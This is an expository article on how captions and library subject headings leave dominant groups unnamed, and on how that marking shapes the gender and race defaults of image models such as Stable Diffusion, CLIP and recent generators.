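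In 2020, Google's image-labelling service replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person", while Amazon's was still sorting faces into male and female in April 2021.

Hanley and colleagues distinguish three doubts that Facebook's explanations tend to conflate. First, the software may be inaccurate. Second, the category may be impossible to determine from a photograph, because race and gender depend on more than looks. Third, the attribute may not matter in this picture, for this reader. Better software removes only the first doubt. A wheelchair, for instance, is easy to recognise and define, but mentioning it may still draw needless attention to someone's disability.

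They also doubt that describing only what is visible avoids the problem. Someone still has to choose the details, and when there are few, readers infer too much from each. A reader who hears "person" and "red nail polish" will probably picture a woman. The features people notice also depend partly on how their society sorts people, so people in a very homogeneous society might have no particular reason to describe skin tone.

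### What current guidelines ask for

Bennett and colleagues point out that general accessibility guidance lacks specifics on when and how to describe people's appearance. Museums, newsrooms and universities have therefore written their own rules, which contradict each other.

News organisations mostly use relevance to decide what to mention. The BBC's *Describing people* allows a text description to mention race or ethnicity only when it is relevant, for example to identify a missing person, and applies the same rule to a hijab or an Afro hairstyle. RTDNA's *Guidelines for Racial Identification*, which the American broadcast journalists' association updated in February 2026, makes an explicit exception for emergency alerts. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Inclusive Language Resources* gives a similar rule for disability and adds that the person should have a diagnosis or use the term themselves.

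The Getty, an arts institution in Los Angeles, applies much the same principle to its digital books. Getty's *Alt Text*, last updated in September 2025, tells writers not to mention skin tone or race unless the surrounding text gives a compelling reason. One of its model descriptions is of a photograph of a man in a white cowboy hat and a pink shirt in front of a laundromat, and it doesn't mention his skin tone.

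Cooper Hewitt, the Smithsonian's design museum in New York, instead holds that writers should generally share whatever a sighted person can see. Its *On Striving for Digital Inclusion* warns that "instincts for political correctness" lead writers to hold back information. The museum's writers describe skin tone, age and visible disabilities, and they name gender when it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable".

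The Amon Carter Museum in Texas takes a middle position, which Padilla (2025) explains in *Behind the Image*. Writers there give race or gender if they know it or have clearly verified it. Otherwise they use words like "person" and "adult", and mention skin tone if it matters to the image. In one of the museum's examples, the writer describes "a smiling Black child" on the lap of "a Black man" but doesn't call them father and daughter, because the writer could not be sure they were.

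Even a guideline that favors describing race, gender and disability may add little about them to the text that dataset builders collect. Cooper Hewitt distinguishes alt text of about fifteen words from a separate long description, and a program that scrapes alt text gets only the short version. The museum's long description of Michelle Obama's official portrait mentions her "medium-dark skin", but the alt text is "Portrait of former First Lady Michelle Obama seated looking directly at us". For a picture of a playground, the long description mentions two children in wheelchairs and the skin tones of several others, while the alt text mentions only a "group of children playing on an accessible playground structure".

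Careful descriptions are also slow to write. At the Amon Carter, 35 staff members had described about 5,000 of the more than 73,000 works online by the time Padilla wrote. Hanley and colleagues say that Facebook users upload 350 million images a day.

### Naming some people, nobody or everybody

Mentioning race only when it is relevant keeps captions short and leaves out detail that would serve no purpose, but captions then state some people's race and not others'. An editor who follows this rule might write "Black" under a photograph from a protest against racism but not under one of a Black gardener, and will seldom think it relevant that someone is white. Each decision may be sensible, but together they mean that "Black" appears mostly in captions about race and "white" hardly appears at all.

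Leaving out everyone's race, gender and disability treats people alike and avoids wrong labels, but readers still imagine people with a race and gender. Some of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed thought that listeners assume everyone is white, cisgender and non-disabled unless told otherwise. Omitting these details does not correct that assumption, including for blind readers who belong to the unmentioned groups. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, use the term "erasing" for a description's failure to recognise people, attributes or objects associated with a social group.

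Labeling everyone would remove both problems, but describers would have to decide the race and gender of strangers. According to Wang and colleagues, this can deny people the chance to identify themselves. It can also reify social groups, which means presenting the link between a visible feature and a group as a fact of nature. The guesses in Flickr30K give a fair idea of how well crowd workers would judge race and gender.

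The people in a picture can resolve much of this by describing themselves. Grice and Mora (2024), in *Accessibility Minute*, a University of Colorado Boulder newsletter, suggest that photographers ask their subjects for a description to use in the alt text. This is the best approach where it is possible, but it doesn't help with crowd scenes, archives or a billion images already on the web.

For pictures of strangers, describing everyone's skin tone seems to meet more of the objections than any other rule. It singles nobody out and requires no guess about identity. But it doesn't address Hoang's concern or the worry about putting too much emphasis on appearance, and it adds two or three words per person. Cooper Hewitt recommends describing skin tone but leaves it out of both short texts quoted above.

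### What reaches the dataset

Dataset builders can remove still more. Wang and colleagues describe how the builders of Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million images with text taken from their alt text, replaced names with general labels, so that an actor's name became "actor". Without the name, a model cannot connect a particular face with a particular person, and a reader cannot look up how that person identifies. MS-COCO's organisers told their workers not to use proper names in the first place.

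In MS-COCO, the pictures behind a plain word like "person" mostly show light-skinned people because the photographs do, and selective naming adds very little to that. Zhao and colleagues estimate that more than 99% of the Black people in the dataset, and nearly all of the white people, get no racial term in their captions. The 18-fold difference in how often the two groups get one is striking evidence of how people write, but it barely changes what the unlabelled captions contain. Among the people whose skin the workers could classify as lighter or darker, about 88.3% were lighter. Removing every caption with a racial term would raise that share by only about 0.05 percentage points. Alt text could differ, since these studies counted only crowd captions.

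Selective naming matters more for racial terms, because models have so few examples to learn them from. Zhao and colleagues trained six image-captioning models on MS-COCO, and five never used a racial term. Rarity can't be the only reason. One of those five, AoANet, wrote "soaked", which occurs 61 times in the training captions, but never "Japanese", which occurs 69 times. The sixth model used racial or cultural terms for 14 images, including ten for which no human describer had used any. It wrongly called one group of people "indians" and a restaurant "mexican".

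A caption also doesn't show why a word is missing. Suppose a shop assistant had uploaded the Getty's laundromat photograph to sell the hat, and typed "man in white cowboy hat". The Getty's writer leaves out the man's race under a policy meant to protect people from needless labelling, while the shop assistant doesn't think about it. Either way, the model is trained on his picture with no word for his skin colour. If the Getty adopted the Amon Carter's rule and could not verify the man's gender, its more considerate caption would replace "man" with "person", and the training text would lose his gender as well.

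## What did library cataloguing already show about unmarked defaults?

Librarians were attaching short descriptions to things long before web authors were, and critics noticed decades ago that these descriptions single out women far more often than men. Most of the evidence concerns Library of Congress Subject Headings, a controlled vocabulary, which is a list of approved terms that cataloguers must choose from when they describe a book's topic. Unlike web captions, the list has written rules, trained users and an office with the power to change it, but many of its gaps are similar to those in captions.

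### How a heading is made and used

Different writers call the same drink "soda pop", "soft drink" or "soda". The Library of Congress makes one of these terms the heading and has the others refer to it, so readers can find all the books on the topic together. Headings also help when language changes. Gross, writing for the American Historical Association (2022), notes that searching documents from the First World War for "World War I" and "post-traumatic stress disorder" finds nothing, because nobody used those phrases at the time.

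Work on the Library of Congress Subject Headings list began in 1898, and most academic libraries in the United States now use it, as do libraries around the world. Cataloguers can combine its terms only as the rules allow. Miller (2026), in *Validating Library of Congress Subject Headings*, gives "Art, Renaissance--Italy--Florence" as a valid combination. "Art, Early Renaissance--Italy--History" is invalid because only some kinds of art heading can take "History". No list covers every heading of each kind, so telling the kinds apart takes judgement. Trained cataloguers can make that judgement, and Miller's program for checking headings uses a language model to make it.

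A cataloguer can propose a new heading only when a book needs one. *SACO Submissions* (2024), a guide from the Middle East Librarians Association, calls this requirement literary warrant. A cataloguer who finds no suitable heading for a book looks up the term reference works use for the topic and submits a proposal. The Library of Congress then publishes the proposal, takes comments from anyone for about a month, and decides. It receives thousands of proposals a year and accepts most of them. According to the Library of Congress' *SACO Proposal Workflow*, an approved heading normally reaches other libraries within nine or ten weeks.

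The Library of Congress also catalogues individual books, and most American libraries copy its records to save work. Koford (2017), in *Engaging an Author in a Critical Reading of Subject Headings*, asked the writer Eli Clare about the subject headings for his essay collection *Exile and Pride*. The three headings were his name, "Women political activists" and "Cerebral palsied", the last two with additions for American biography. Clare describes himself as white, disabled and genderqueer. The headings therefore identify his disability and class him as a woman, but do not mention that he is white. When he first saw them, he wondered, "Have they really read the book?" Koford checked several library catalogues and found none that had changed or added to the headings.

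### "Women as accountants"

Complaints about the list are nearly a century old. In the 1930s, Dorothy Porter at Howard University and several other librarians wrote their own headings for works by and about Black people because the official ones were poorly suited to those works.

The best-known critic, Sanford Berman, objected in *Prejudices and Antipathies* (1971) to headings such as "Women as accountants" and "Women as astronauts", which had no counterparts like "Men as accountants". *Marking Gender* (Park and Tosaka, 2026) quotes his view that these headings rested on a "wholly indefensible stereotype" that confined women to "hearth and home". The headings marked women accountants as exceptions to a male default.

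In 1977, Joan Marshall published *On Equal Terms*, an alternative vocabulary for books about women, intended to replace biased terms and add missing ones. Marshall also described how a general word can be used for just one of the groups it covers, so that "accountants" means accountants of any sex in one record and male accountants in another. A reader who wants books about men in accounting then cannot separate them from books about accounting as a profession.

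Hope Olson, who wrote about naming in library catalogues in the early 2000s, traced part of the problem to the books. Authors who wrote only about male accountants often didn't say so, whereas books about women accountants made gender part of the topic. Olson later argued that library classification inherits Aristotle's division of things into A and not-A, with A as the dominant side.

In *Representing Normal*, Emily Drabinski points out that library catalogues leave the default group unnamed. The headings include "African American women", but white women appear simply as "Women". For occupations, the assumed gender varies, so "Astronauts" is taken to mean men and "Nurses" to mean women.

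### Counting the headings

In November 2023, Park and Tosaka searched the list for headings that name groups of people and contain "women", "female", "men" or "male". They left out words with a gender built in, such as "wives" and "businesswomen". They found 2,343 headings, 91.4% of them feminine. They then checked which headings had a counterpart that differed only in the gender word. The table shows the totals and some of their categories. A heading such as "African American women surgeons" counts in two categories.

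| Category | Feminine headings | Without a masculine pair | Masculine headings | Without a feminine pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,142 | 94.1% | 201 | 37.3% |
| Occupation or activity | 1,068 | 97.3% | 43 | 34.9% |
| Ethnicity, nationality or language | 981 | 96.6% | 47 | 29.8% |
| Athletics | 68 | 95.6% | 7 | 42.9% |
| Medical condition or disability | 20 | 75.0% | 8 | 37.5% |
| Age | 28 | 71.4% | 18 | 55.6% |

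The 37.3% is too high, because the official counterpart of "Gay men" is "Lesbians", which the search left out. Counting those pairs would lower the figure to about 27%.

Unpaired headings mostly name people in roles where writers did not expect them. "Women carpenters", "Women surgeons" and "Women presidents" have no masculine counterpart, and "Male quiltmakers" and "Male cheerleaders" have no feminine one. "Tall women" and "Short men" are also unpaired. Most unpaired feminine headings about age concern middle-aged or older women, while most of the masculine ones concern young men.

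Ethnic groups have roughly equal numbers of men and women, so expectations about roles can't explain their headings. About 170 headings for Indigenous peoples of the Americas, such as "Choctaw women" and "Quechua women", exist only in the feminine form. Only two headings for Navajo women have masculine counterparts.

Some of this imbalance comes from the books being catalogued. As women's studies grew, it produced many books about women in particular professions and communities, and under literary warrant cataloguers could create a heading for each new topic. Books about men were seldom presented as being specifically about men.

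But cataloguers also left men unnamed in headings when a book did name them. Park and Tosaka found that a 1984 study of Iñupiat men and women in the wage economy had the heading "Inuit women", but nothing closer to a heading for the men than "Inuit". A 2024 biography of Sylvia Plath is under "Women poets, American", while a biography of James Buchanan Elmore from the same year is under "Poets, American".

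### Stereotypes and statistics

In *Scientists & Women Scientists*, Warburton, Kemp and Frermann (2025) compared the headings with Wikipedia's categories and with phrases in Google's collection of books. They sorted gendered terms into women-only, men-only and paired terms. In the book data, they treated a phrase as paired if women accounted for 40–60% of its uses.

The subject headings had a larger share of women-only terms than the books did, both overall and for jobs. Wikipedia's job categories were about as lopsided as the book phrases, and nearly all of its categories for ethnic and national groups came in pairs.

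The comparison with books probably makes the headings look somewhat worse than they are. Warburton and colleagues dropped any phrase whose masculine or feminine version appeared fewer than 100 times, which removes the most one-sided phrases from the book data. They didn't filter the headings this way, so "Choctaw women" counts as a women-only heading even if books hardly ever mention "Choctaw men". The comparison with Wikipedia doesn't have this problem.

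They also asked whether marking follows the real share of women in a job or the share that people imagine. They took the real share from American employment data and the imagined share from an earlier experiment in which people estimated how many women each group contained. The imagined share predicted marking better in the subject headings and on Wikipedia. But only 57 jobs in the headings and 37 on Wikipedia had both figures, and the evidence was positive but not strong by the usual standard for such comparisons. In the book phrases, neither figure improved the prediction.

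If the result holds, people mark whoever surprises them, and accurate employment statistics won't predict which workers get an extra word. People may do the same when they describe photographs. Warburton and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda in which people tended to name male athletes by their sport and more often named female athletes by their gender. Describing a skier as a "woman" marks her gender and leaves out the skiing.

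The Library of Congress added 1,960 gendered headings between 1990 and 2019, but the proportions of women-only, men-only and paired headings did not change. In 2004, all of Wikipedia's gendered categories for ethnic and national groups were for women only. Paired categories rose sharply in 2012, and by 2019 the set was fairly balanced. Warburton and colleagues suspect that Wikipedia changed faster because anyone can edit it, while a new Library of Congress heading needs central approval and evidence from books. They did not test this explanation, and criticism of Wikipedia's gender bias in the early 2010s may also have contributed.

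### Seven years to replace "Illegal aliens"

In 2014, undocumented students at Dartmouth College found the heading "Illegal aliens" in their library's catalogue and demanded its replacement. The Library of Congress had introduced the heading as "Aliens, Illegal" in 1980 and reworded it in 1993. Books and legal reference works used the phrase, so the Library had adopted it under its usual rule.

Dartmouth's students and librarians proposed "Undocumented immigrants" that July, and the Library refused in December. According to a later decision, which Taylor reposted in full, the Library reasoned that the phrase did not mean the same thing as "illegal aliens", because some of the people concerned have documents and some don't intend to immigrate. It also noted that *Black's Law Dictionary* and other legal authorities still used "illegal aliens".

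In January 2016, the American Library Association passed a resolution, drafted by Gross, that called for the Library of Congress to replace the heading "Illegal aliens" with "Undocumented immigrants". Two months later, the Library agreed that the old phrase had become pejorative but rejected the proposed replacement. It chose two headings to be used together, "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration". Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term 'Illegal Aliens'* (2016) reported that about 6,900 catalogue records needed revising.

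Representative Diane Black then introduced a bill in Congress to block the change, and it gained 35 co-sponsors, according to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*. A House subcommittee also told the Library to keep certain terms that matched federal law. The bill failed and the instruction never became part of the budget law, but in May 2016 the Library announced a survey and further study instead of making the change. It said nothing more publicly for over five years.

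The American Library Association (2021) reaffirmed its position in June, and the Library announced the replacement on 12 November. "Aliens" became "Noncitizens". The US Government Publishing Office notice *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings "Aliens" and "Illegal Aliens"* explains that "Illegal aliens" became a combination of "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". The word "illegal" now described the act instead of the people. Gross considers this an improvement, but thinks library users will still encounter the vilification that the word conveys.

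By then, more than seven years had passed since Dartmouth's proposal, and dozens of libraries had changed the heading "Illegal aliens" in their own catalogues. The National Library of New Zealand later updated its records to match the new terms. The Library of Congress kept the old phrase as a former heading that directs readers to "Noncitizens", so a search for it still leads to the books.

Central control can also produce changes that other libraries reject. After a presidential order renamed Lake Ontario "Lake America", the Library of Congress changed its heading to match. Library and Archives Canada told its staff to stop using the new heading and created its own with the old name, according to Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)"* (2026).

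### Renaming, adding and naming the default

Renaming a heading can remove an insult, but it doesn't change which groups get a heading. "Cripples" became "Handicapped" and later "People with disabilities". "Women as accountants" became "Women accountants", which makes them sound less unusual, but there is still no heading for "Male accountants". When "Illegal aliens" was replaced, "Women illegal aliens" became "Women noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", which removed "aliens" but still marked women.

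Adding a marked heading names people or topics that the list had ignored. Drabinski's example is "Gender non-conforming", which was added after a campaign by the cataloguer Netanel Ganin, although the list has no "Gender conforming". In Drabinski's view, each addition makes the less powerful group easier to study but leaves the dominant group unnamed, so the dominant group is still treated as people in general. By this argument, white men could remain the default even in a catalogue with headings for every minority.

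One reply is that people need subject headings to find books. Koford cites research showing that the headings improve keyword searches and lead readers to works they would otherwise miss. Drabinski accepts that naming helps retrieval, but wants cataloguers to name the norm as well. These positions are compatible because one is about what a reader can find today and the other is about what the whole list of headings implies.

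A marked heading can also hide a book from readers who search for the general word. A search under "Scientists" may miss a book whose only heading is "Women scientists". For biographies, the rules therefore require both headings, such as "Women architects" and "Architects", but Park and Tosaka found no consistent rule for other kinds of book. They also discuss splitting headings into separate parts. A book about Navajo women weavers and Asian American men would then have the headings "Navajo", "Asian American", "Women", "Men" and "Weavers". A search for Navajo men would wrongly return it.

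The least common way to correct an unmarked default is to name it. In 2006, the Library of Congress changed "God" to "God (Christianity)", in line with its headings for the gods of other religions. It added "Male lawyers" in 2010, long after it had a heading for women lawyers. The order was reversed for nurses, with "Male nurses" in place by 1986 and "Women nurses" added only in 2016.

This is the only one of the three repairs that deals with Drabinski's objection, but it faces several obstacles. Under literary warrant, a heading needs a book on its subject, and authors seldom write about, say, male accountants as such. Existing books about men stay under the general heading until someone recatalogues them. Cataloguers also follow a rule against listing subtopics that a broader heading already covers. If "Eskimo men" had existed, this rule might at least have treated both sexes alike, since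 a book about Eskimo men and women might, as Park and Tosaka note, have ended up with neither gendered heading.

Wikipedia's categories for ethnic and national groups show that pairing marked and unmarked categories can work on a large scale. Its editors could create a category for Canadian men without needing a book about them first.

### How far the comparison with captions goes

Cataloguers, like caption writers, tend to name the exception. The crowd workers who wrote "Asian baby" more readily than "white baby" were describing strangers' photographs quickly for small payments. Cataloguers have training, a detailed manual and an editorial office, yet their vocabulary has the same kind of asymmetry. More careful caption writers would therefore probably not remove the asymmetry unless their instructions addressed it directly. Literary warrant, like scraping, also carries over earlier writers'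 omissions.

A closed list makes omissions much easier to find, though. Anyone can search the subject headings and see that "Male accountants" is missing. Counting the word "white" in web captions shows little until someone also works out how many white people are pictured. Once librarians find a gap, they can propose a heading, and libraries everywhere can adopt it, but nobody can issue a new rule to the millions of people who have already written alt text. Park and Tosaka make a similar point about language in general, where reform is slow and scattered because no central authority controls usage.

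Headings also describe a book's subject, which may have no gender. A general guide to accounting as a career belongs under "Accountants", and a reader who pictures a man can open the book and learn that accountants aren't all men. An image model has to draw a particular accountant, so its picture shows the default that a catalogue only implies.

Library catalogues and image-generating models differ most in how people correct mistakes. A librarian can open any of the 6,900 records affected by the "Illegal aliens" decision, replace the phrase and leave the rest of the catalogue alone. If 6,900 training captions contained the same phrase, rewriting them might take no longer, but it would not change a model already trained on them, because a model does not use its captions after training. What it learned from them is spread across millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which also handle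 its other words, so an editor could not correct the meaning of "accountant" by changing a single weight. Developers can train a new model on the corrected captions, or train the finished one further and check whether its pictures of other things have changed too.

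## How does an unmarked default in captions become a model's default?

When caption writers specify "female mechanic" for women but seldom "male mechanic" for men, the pictures captioned just "mechanic" include fewer women. A prompt that says only "mechanic" most resembles those captions, so the pictures paired with them largely determine the model's default.

The size of the shift depends on how often writers name each gender. Let w be the share of women among all pictured mechanics, m_F the share of those women whose captions give their gender, and m_M the same share for the men. The unmarked captions then show women and men in the proportion w(1 − m_F) to (1 − w)(1 − m_M), which gives

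odds of a woman among unmarked captions = w/(1 − w) × (1 − m_F)/(1 − m_M)

The fraction with w is the odds over all the pictures, and the other fraction is the correction for marking.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined LAION captions that mention mechanics. Captions gave the gender of 68% of the women and 30% of the men. Suppose that 1,000 pictures show mechanics and that 100 of these are women. The captions leave gender out for 32 of the women and 630 of the men, so women make up 32 of 662 unmarked pictures, or 4.8%. A model that had learned these pairs perfectly would draw a woman for "mechanic" about one time in twenty, although one pictured mechanic in ten is a woman. (The 10% is an assumption to keep the numbers simple. In the actual sample it was 17.6%, which marking would lower to 8.9%.)

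How far the default shifts depends only on the ratio between the two unmarked shares. If writers named the gender of 90% of the women and 90% of the men, the default would not move. The 18-fold difference in MS-COCO's racial terms barely matters because the terms are so rare that the correction is 0.995. Writers marked women mechanics only 2.3 times as often as men, yet the correction there is 0.46.

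Adding pictures of women doesn't necessarily change the model's default. If a developer added 500 pictures captioned "female mechanic" to the thousand above, women would be 40% of all pictured mechanics, but the pictures with unmarked captions would still show 32 women and 630 men. The model would get no additional training on what "mechanic" looks like without the word "female".

This assumes that the model fully separates marked captions from unmarked ones. Real models partly blur the two, which should pull the default back towards the overall share. If marking were the only cause, the model in the example should draw women between 4.8% and 10% of the time.

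Pronouns and first names also reveal gender, so Seshadri and colleagues counted them along with words like "female". A caption like "Jo Anne Young Art Teacher" takes a woman's picture out of the unmarked group, though its writer probably didn't intend to mark her gender. When dataset builders replace names with general labels, as they did for Conceptual Captions, such pictures return to the unmarked group.

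Caption writers also seem to mark whichever gender is unusual for the job, much as the library headings had "Male nurses" decades before "Women nurses". Across 62 occupations, the more women the pictures showed, the less often captions used female words (correlation −0.458).

### A test on Stable Diffusion

Training pushes a model to reproduce the mix of pictures in its data, so it is puzzling when a generator shows engineers as male even more often than the data does. Several earlier studies had reported this exaggeration, called bias amplification. Seshadri and colleagues suspected that part of it came from comparing training captions and prompts that were worded differently.

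For each of the 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training captions from LAION's English pairs. They also used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 500 pictures for each of four prompts: "A photo of the face of a …", "A portrait photo of a …", "A photo of a … smiling" and "A photo of a … at work". They kept pictures with a single face and used CLIP to label its gender, discarding uncertain cases. In a check of 200 pictures, CLIP's labels matched the majority of seven human raters in 98% of cases.

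If T is the percentage of women in the training pictures and G the percentage in the generated ones, then

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

which is how many points further the generated pictures are from an even split.

In the paper's opening example, women appear in 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. But women appear in 40% of the training pictures whose captions specify a gender and only 10% of those whose captions don't. The prompt doesn't specify a gender either, so when the generated pictures are compared with training pictures that have similar captions, there is no amplification.

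The odds formula reproduces this example exactly. The three training percentages imply that half the captions give a gender, including 80% of those for women and 40% of those for men. Multiplying the overall odds of 1 to 3 by 0.2/0.6, the ratio of the shares of women's and men's captions that omit gender, gives 1 to 9, or 10%.

The table shows the average amplification across occupations and prompts as Seshadri and colleagues made the texts more alike.

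| Comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Prompts against all captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Prompts against captions that give no gender | 8.66 |
| Prompts against the captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Prompts against similar captions that give no gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions that give no gender, used as prompts | 2.05 |

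Marking accounts for only part of the drop from 12.57 points to 4.35. Removing captions that give a gender lowers the average by 3.9 points on its own (31% of the original average), and by 2.4 points (19%) once the captions are worded like the prompts.

Similar wording has a larger effect. Randomly chosen captions containing "president" describe people such as the heads of a cricket board and a local business association, whereas the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produces images of national leaders, often American ones. The captions most similar to the prompt are also mainly about national leaders. The short prompt therefore selects one meaning of "president", and national leaders may be more uniformly male than presidents in general.

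The figure of 0.68 makes the model look better than it should. A close match is almost guaranteed because 59.5% of the captions give a gender, and the model follows those captions 98.4% of the time. The 2.05 points for captions without a gender are more informative, but they are still only a sixth of the amplification that the simple comparison suggested.

### What matching the texts leaves unexplained

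The remaining 4.35 points are an average over prompts with quite different results. The remainder is 1.11 points for "the face of" and 3.06 for "smiling", neither of which Seshadri and colleagues could statistically distinguish from zero. It is 4.05 points for "at work" and 8.72 for "a portrait photo", both more than chance would explain.

Small changes in wording can reverse a default. Women appeared in 9.4% of the model's portraits of attorneys and in 65.1% of its pictures of attorneys at work. Because the default depends on the whole phrase, a single percentage for "attorney" would mean little.

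The odds formula fits mechanics badly. It predicts a default of about 8.9% women, or somewhat more if the model blurs marked and unmarked captions, but three of the prompts gave 1.6% or less and "at work" gave 35.3%. The engineer example also fits more neatly than the rest of the evidence. In the full results, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 10.6% women for "the face of an engineer" but no more than 1.6% for the other three prompts. Marking usually predicts the direction of the skew correctly, but something else has a large effect on its size.

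In five occupations, the majority gender flipped between the training pictures and the generated ones. Women made up 42.8% of authors in the training pictures and 83.6% in the generated pictures of faces, while their share of supervisors fell from 65.2% to 18.3%. Marking alone could explain these reversals only if caption writers left out gender nearly seven times as often for women authors as for men, and about eight times as often for men supervisors as for women, which seems unlikely. Seshadri and colleagues left these occupations out of their averages and don't explain the reversals.

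They also could not rule out CLIP's text encoder as a cause. It brings in associations from a different set of captions, which OpenAI has never released.

### CLIP's default person

CLIP also has an unmarked default, which it applies to white faces more often than to others. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested CLIP on FairFace, a set of 86,744 face photographs that crowd workers had sorted into seven racial or ethnic groups. For each face, they compared CLIP's score for "a photo of a person" with its scores for seven texts that named a group, such as "a photo of a Black person". The text that named no group scored highest for 47.9% of white faces, just under 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and 5.0% or less of the faces in each of the Black, Latino, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian groups.

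Wolfe and Caliskan repeated the comparison with labels for gender and age. The plain text ranked above the gender labels for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. It ranked above the age labels for about 58% of people in their thirties but fewer than 7% of people over 70. The gap between men and women was wider among people in their fifties, where the plain text ranked higher for 47.4% of men and 25.3% of women.

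In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on adult faces from three datasets. One of these, CausalFace, consists of computer-generated faces in which race, gender and other features vary independently, so a difference in pose or lighting can't be mistaken for a difference in race. They compared the plain text only with the label that fitted each face. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the plain text won.

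| Faces | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51.2 | 54.1 | 32.6 |
| Black | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Asian | 0.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Men | 2.9 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Women | 6.6 | 0.0 | 11.6 |

The racial default appears in all three datasets. The gender default appears only in UTKFace and is reversed in CausalFace, so Wolfe and Caliskan's result for gender is much less secure. The replication shows that the racial result doesn't depend on one set of photographs, but because both teams used the same version of CLIP, it doesn't show whether other models share it.

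It would be a mistake to read these percentages as marking rates. CLIP preferred a racial label for at least 95% of Black faces, whereas MS-COCO's writers hardly ever used one. The difference comes from how contrastive training scores a text. In theory, a perfectly trained model's score for a text and a picture rises with

p(text | picture) / p(text)

which is how much more often the text accompanies such pictures than pictures in general. Suppose that 80 of every 100 pictured people are white and 10 are Black, and that writers name everyone's race correctly but equally rarely. "White person" then accompanies white faces 1.25 times as often as faces in general, while "Black person" accompanies Black faces ten times as often. The plain word "person" scores 1 for everybody. The specific label wins easily for a Black face, but only narrowly for a white one, where small errors can tip the result.

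CLIP could treat white people as the default just because its data contains more of them, even if caption writers mentioned everyone's race equally often. Another experiment makes it less convincing that numbers alone explain the default. In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) blended photographs of Black, Asian and Latino people into photographs of white people in steps of 5%, and tracked how CLIP scored each image against racial labels and the word "person". In the series from Black to white men, the score for "Black" changed with the mixture, while the scores for "White" and "person" stayed nearly flat and nearly equal. Across all the series, the score for "person" correlated with the score for "White" at 0.60 to 0.82, and with the other racial labels at only 0.11 to 0.40.

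If caption writers called white people "white" as consistently as they call Black people "Black", the score for "white" should have risen as the faces became whiter. It stayed flat, which suggests that CLIP never learned a strong link between the word and white faces. We would expect this if writers seldom call anyone white except to draw a contrast. Captions also often use "white" to describe shirts and walls, which may contribute to the result.

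### How much do simple counts explain?

LAION-400M can be inspected, unlike CLIP's original data. By Girrbach and colleagues' labels, about 42% of the people it shows are men and 35% are women, with the rest unclear or mixed. White people make up about 28% of everyone detected, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. For more than half of the people, the classifier found no clear cue to race or ethnicity.

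White people also appear with less culturally specific subjects. Girrbach and colleagues had a model describe each person, then looked for the topics most typical of each group. These included ageing, pregnancy and flowers for white people, and Indian religions, cricket and Bollywood for South Asian people. Their method contributed to this contrast because they trained their race classifier on pictures found through country names and related keywords.

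The researchers tested how well their counts predict gender bias in models, using more than 2,000 words for kinds of people. They generated 100 usable pictures per word, where possible, with two versions of Stable Diffusion. The share of women in the data explained 63–64% of the variation in gender bias between words in the generated pictures. For one widely used CLIP model, it explained 57–71%, depending on the test photographs.

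These figures are compatible with a good deal of amplification. The percentage of variation explained measures how well the counts predict differences between words, not whether the model draws as many women as the data contains. If a model drew exactly half that many for every word, the counts would still explain 100% of the variation.

The counts also mix marked and unmarked captions. Separating them, as the odds formula requires, might account for some of the missing third. Girrbach and colleagues instead tried curved fits, which added only one to three percentage points. They suggest that some bias spreads indirectly, when a word often appears beside another word that has its own gender association. They could reach no conclusion about race because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who weren't white.

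### Defaults in recent models

Newer models still have strong defaults. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as available in late January 2026. Each model made 400 pictures for each of four prompts, all ending in "photorealistic". A face-analysis program then estimated gender, race and age. The table gives the percentage of women.

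| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5 | 0.8 |
| "an individual" | 89.8 | 8.0 |
| "a person" | 99.0 | 36.2 |
| "someone" | 99.5 | 72.5 |
| All four | 93.7 | 29.4 |

The program classified about 96% of the people in Gemini's images and 97% of those in GPT's as white. It estimated their average age at 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT. But Gemini's images showed a wider range of skin tones, while around nine in ten of the people in GPT's had one of the two lightest skin types on a six-point scale.

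Web captions alone can't easily explain the opposite gender defaults, unless Google and OpenAI trained on very different captions. Balestrio suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its data, and that GPT may follow its data more closely. This is a guess, since he could only examine the models' outputs. Some systems also rewrite prompts before generating a picture, and the rewriting alone can add a gender. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) shows "a cab driver" expanded into a prompt that mentions "his weathered face".

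Marking can't easily explain the white default either. Suppose white people are 60% of those pictured in the training data, roughly their share among the people in LAION-400M who received a racial label. Even if writers never called anyone white, they would have to name the race of about 94% of everyone else for white people to make up 96% of those with unmarked captions. Alt text may well mention race more often than MS-COCO's captions do, but it is unlikely to do so that often. White people may be a larger majority in the companies' training data, which neither has published, or later training may have narrowed the range of people the models depict.

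*IMPLICIT-Bench* (September 2026) found that all four models it tested drew a white couple for a prompt about a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony. It also found that defaults can interfere when the prompt does specify an attribute. Two of the models, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, followed requests that fitted the stereotype much more often than requests that went against it, and the gap grew with the strength of the default.

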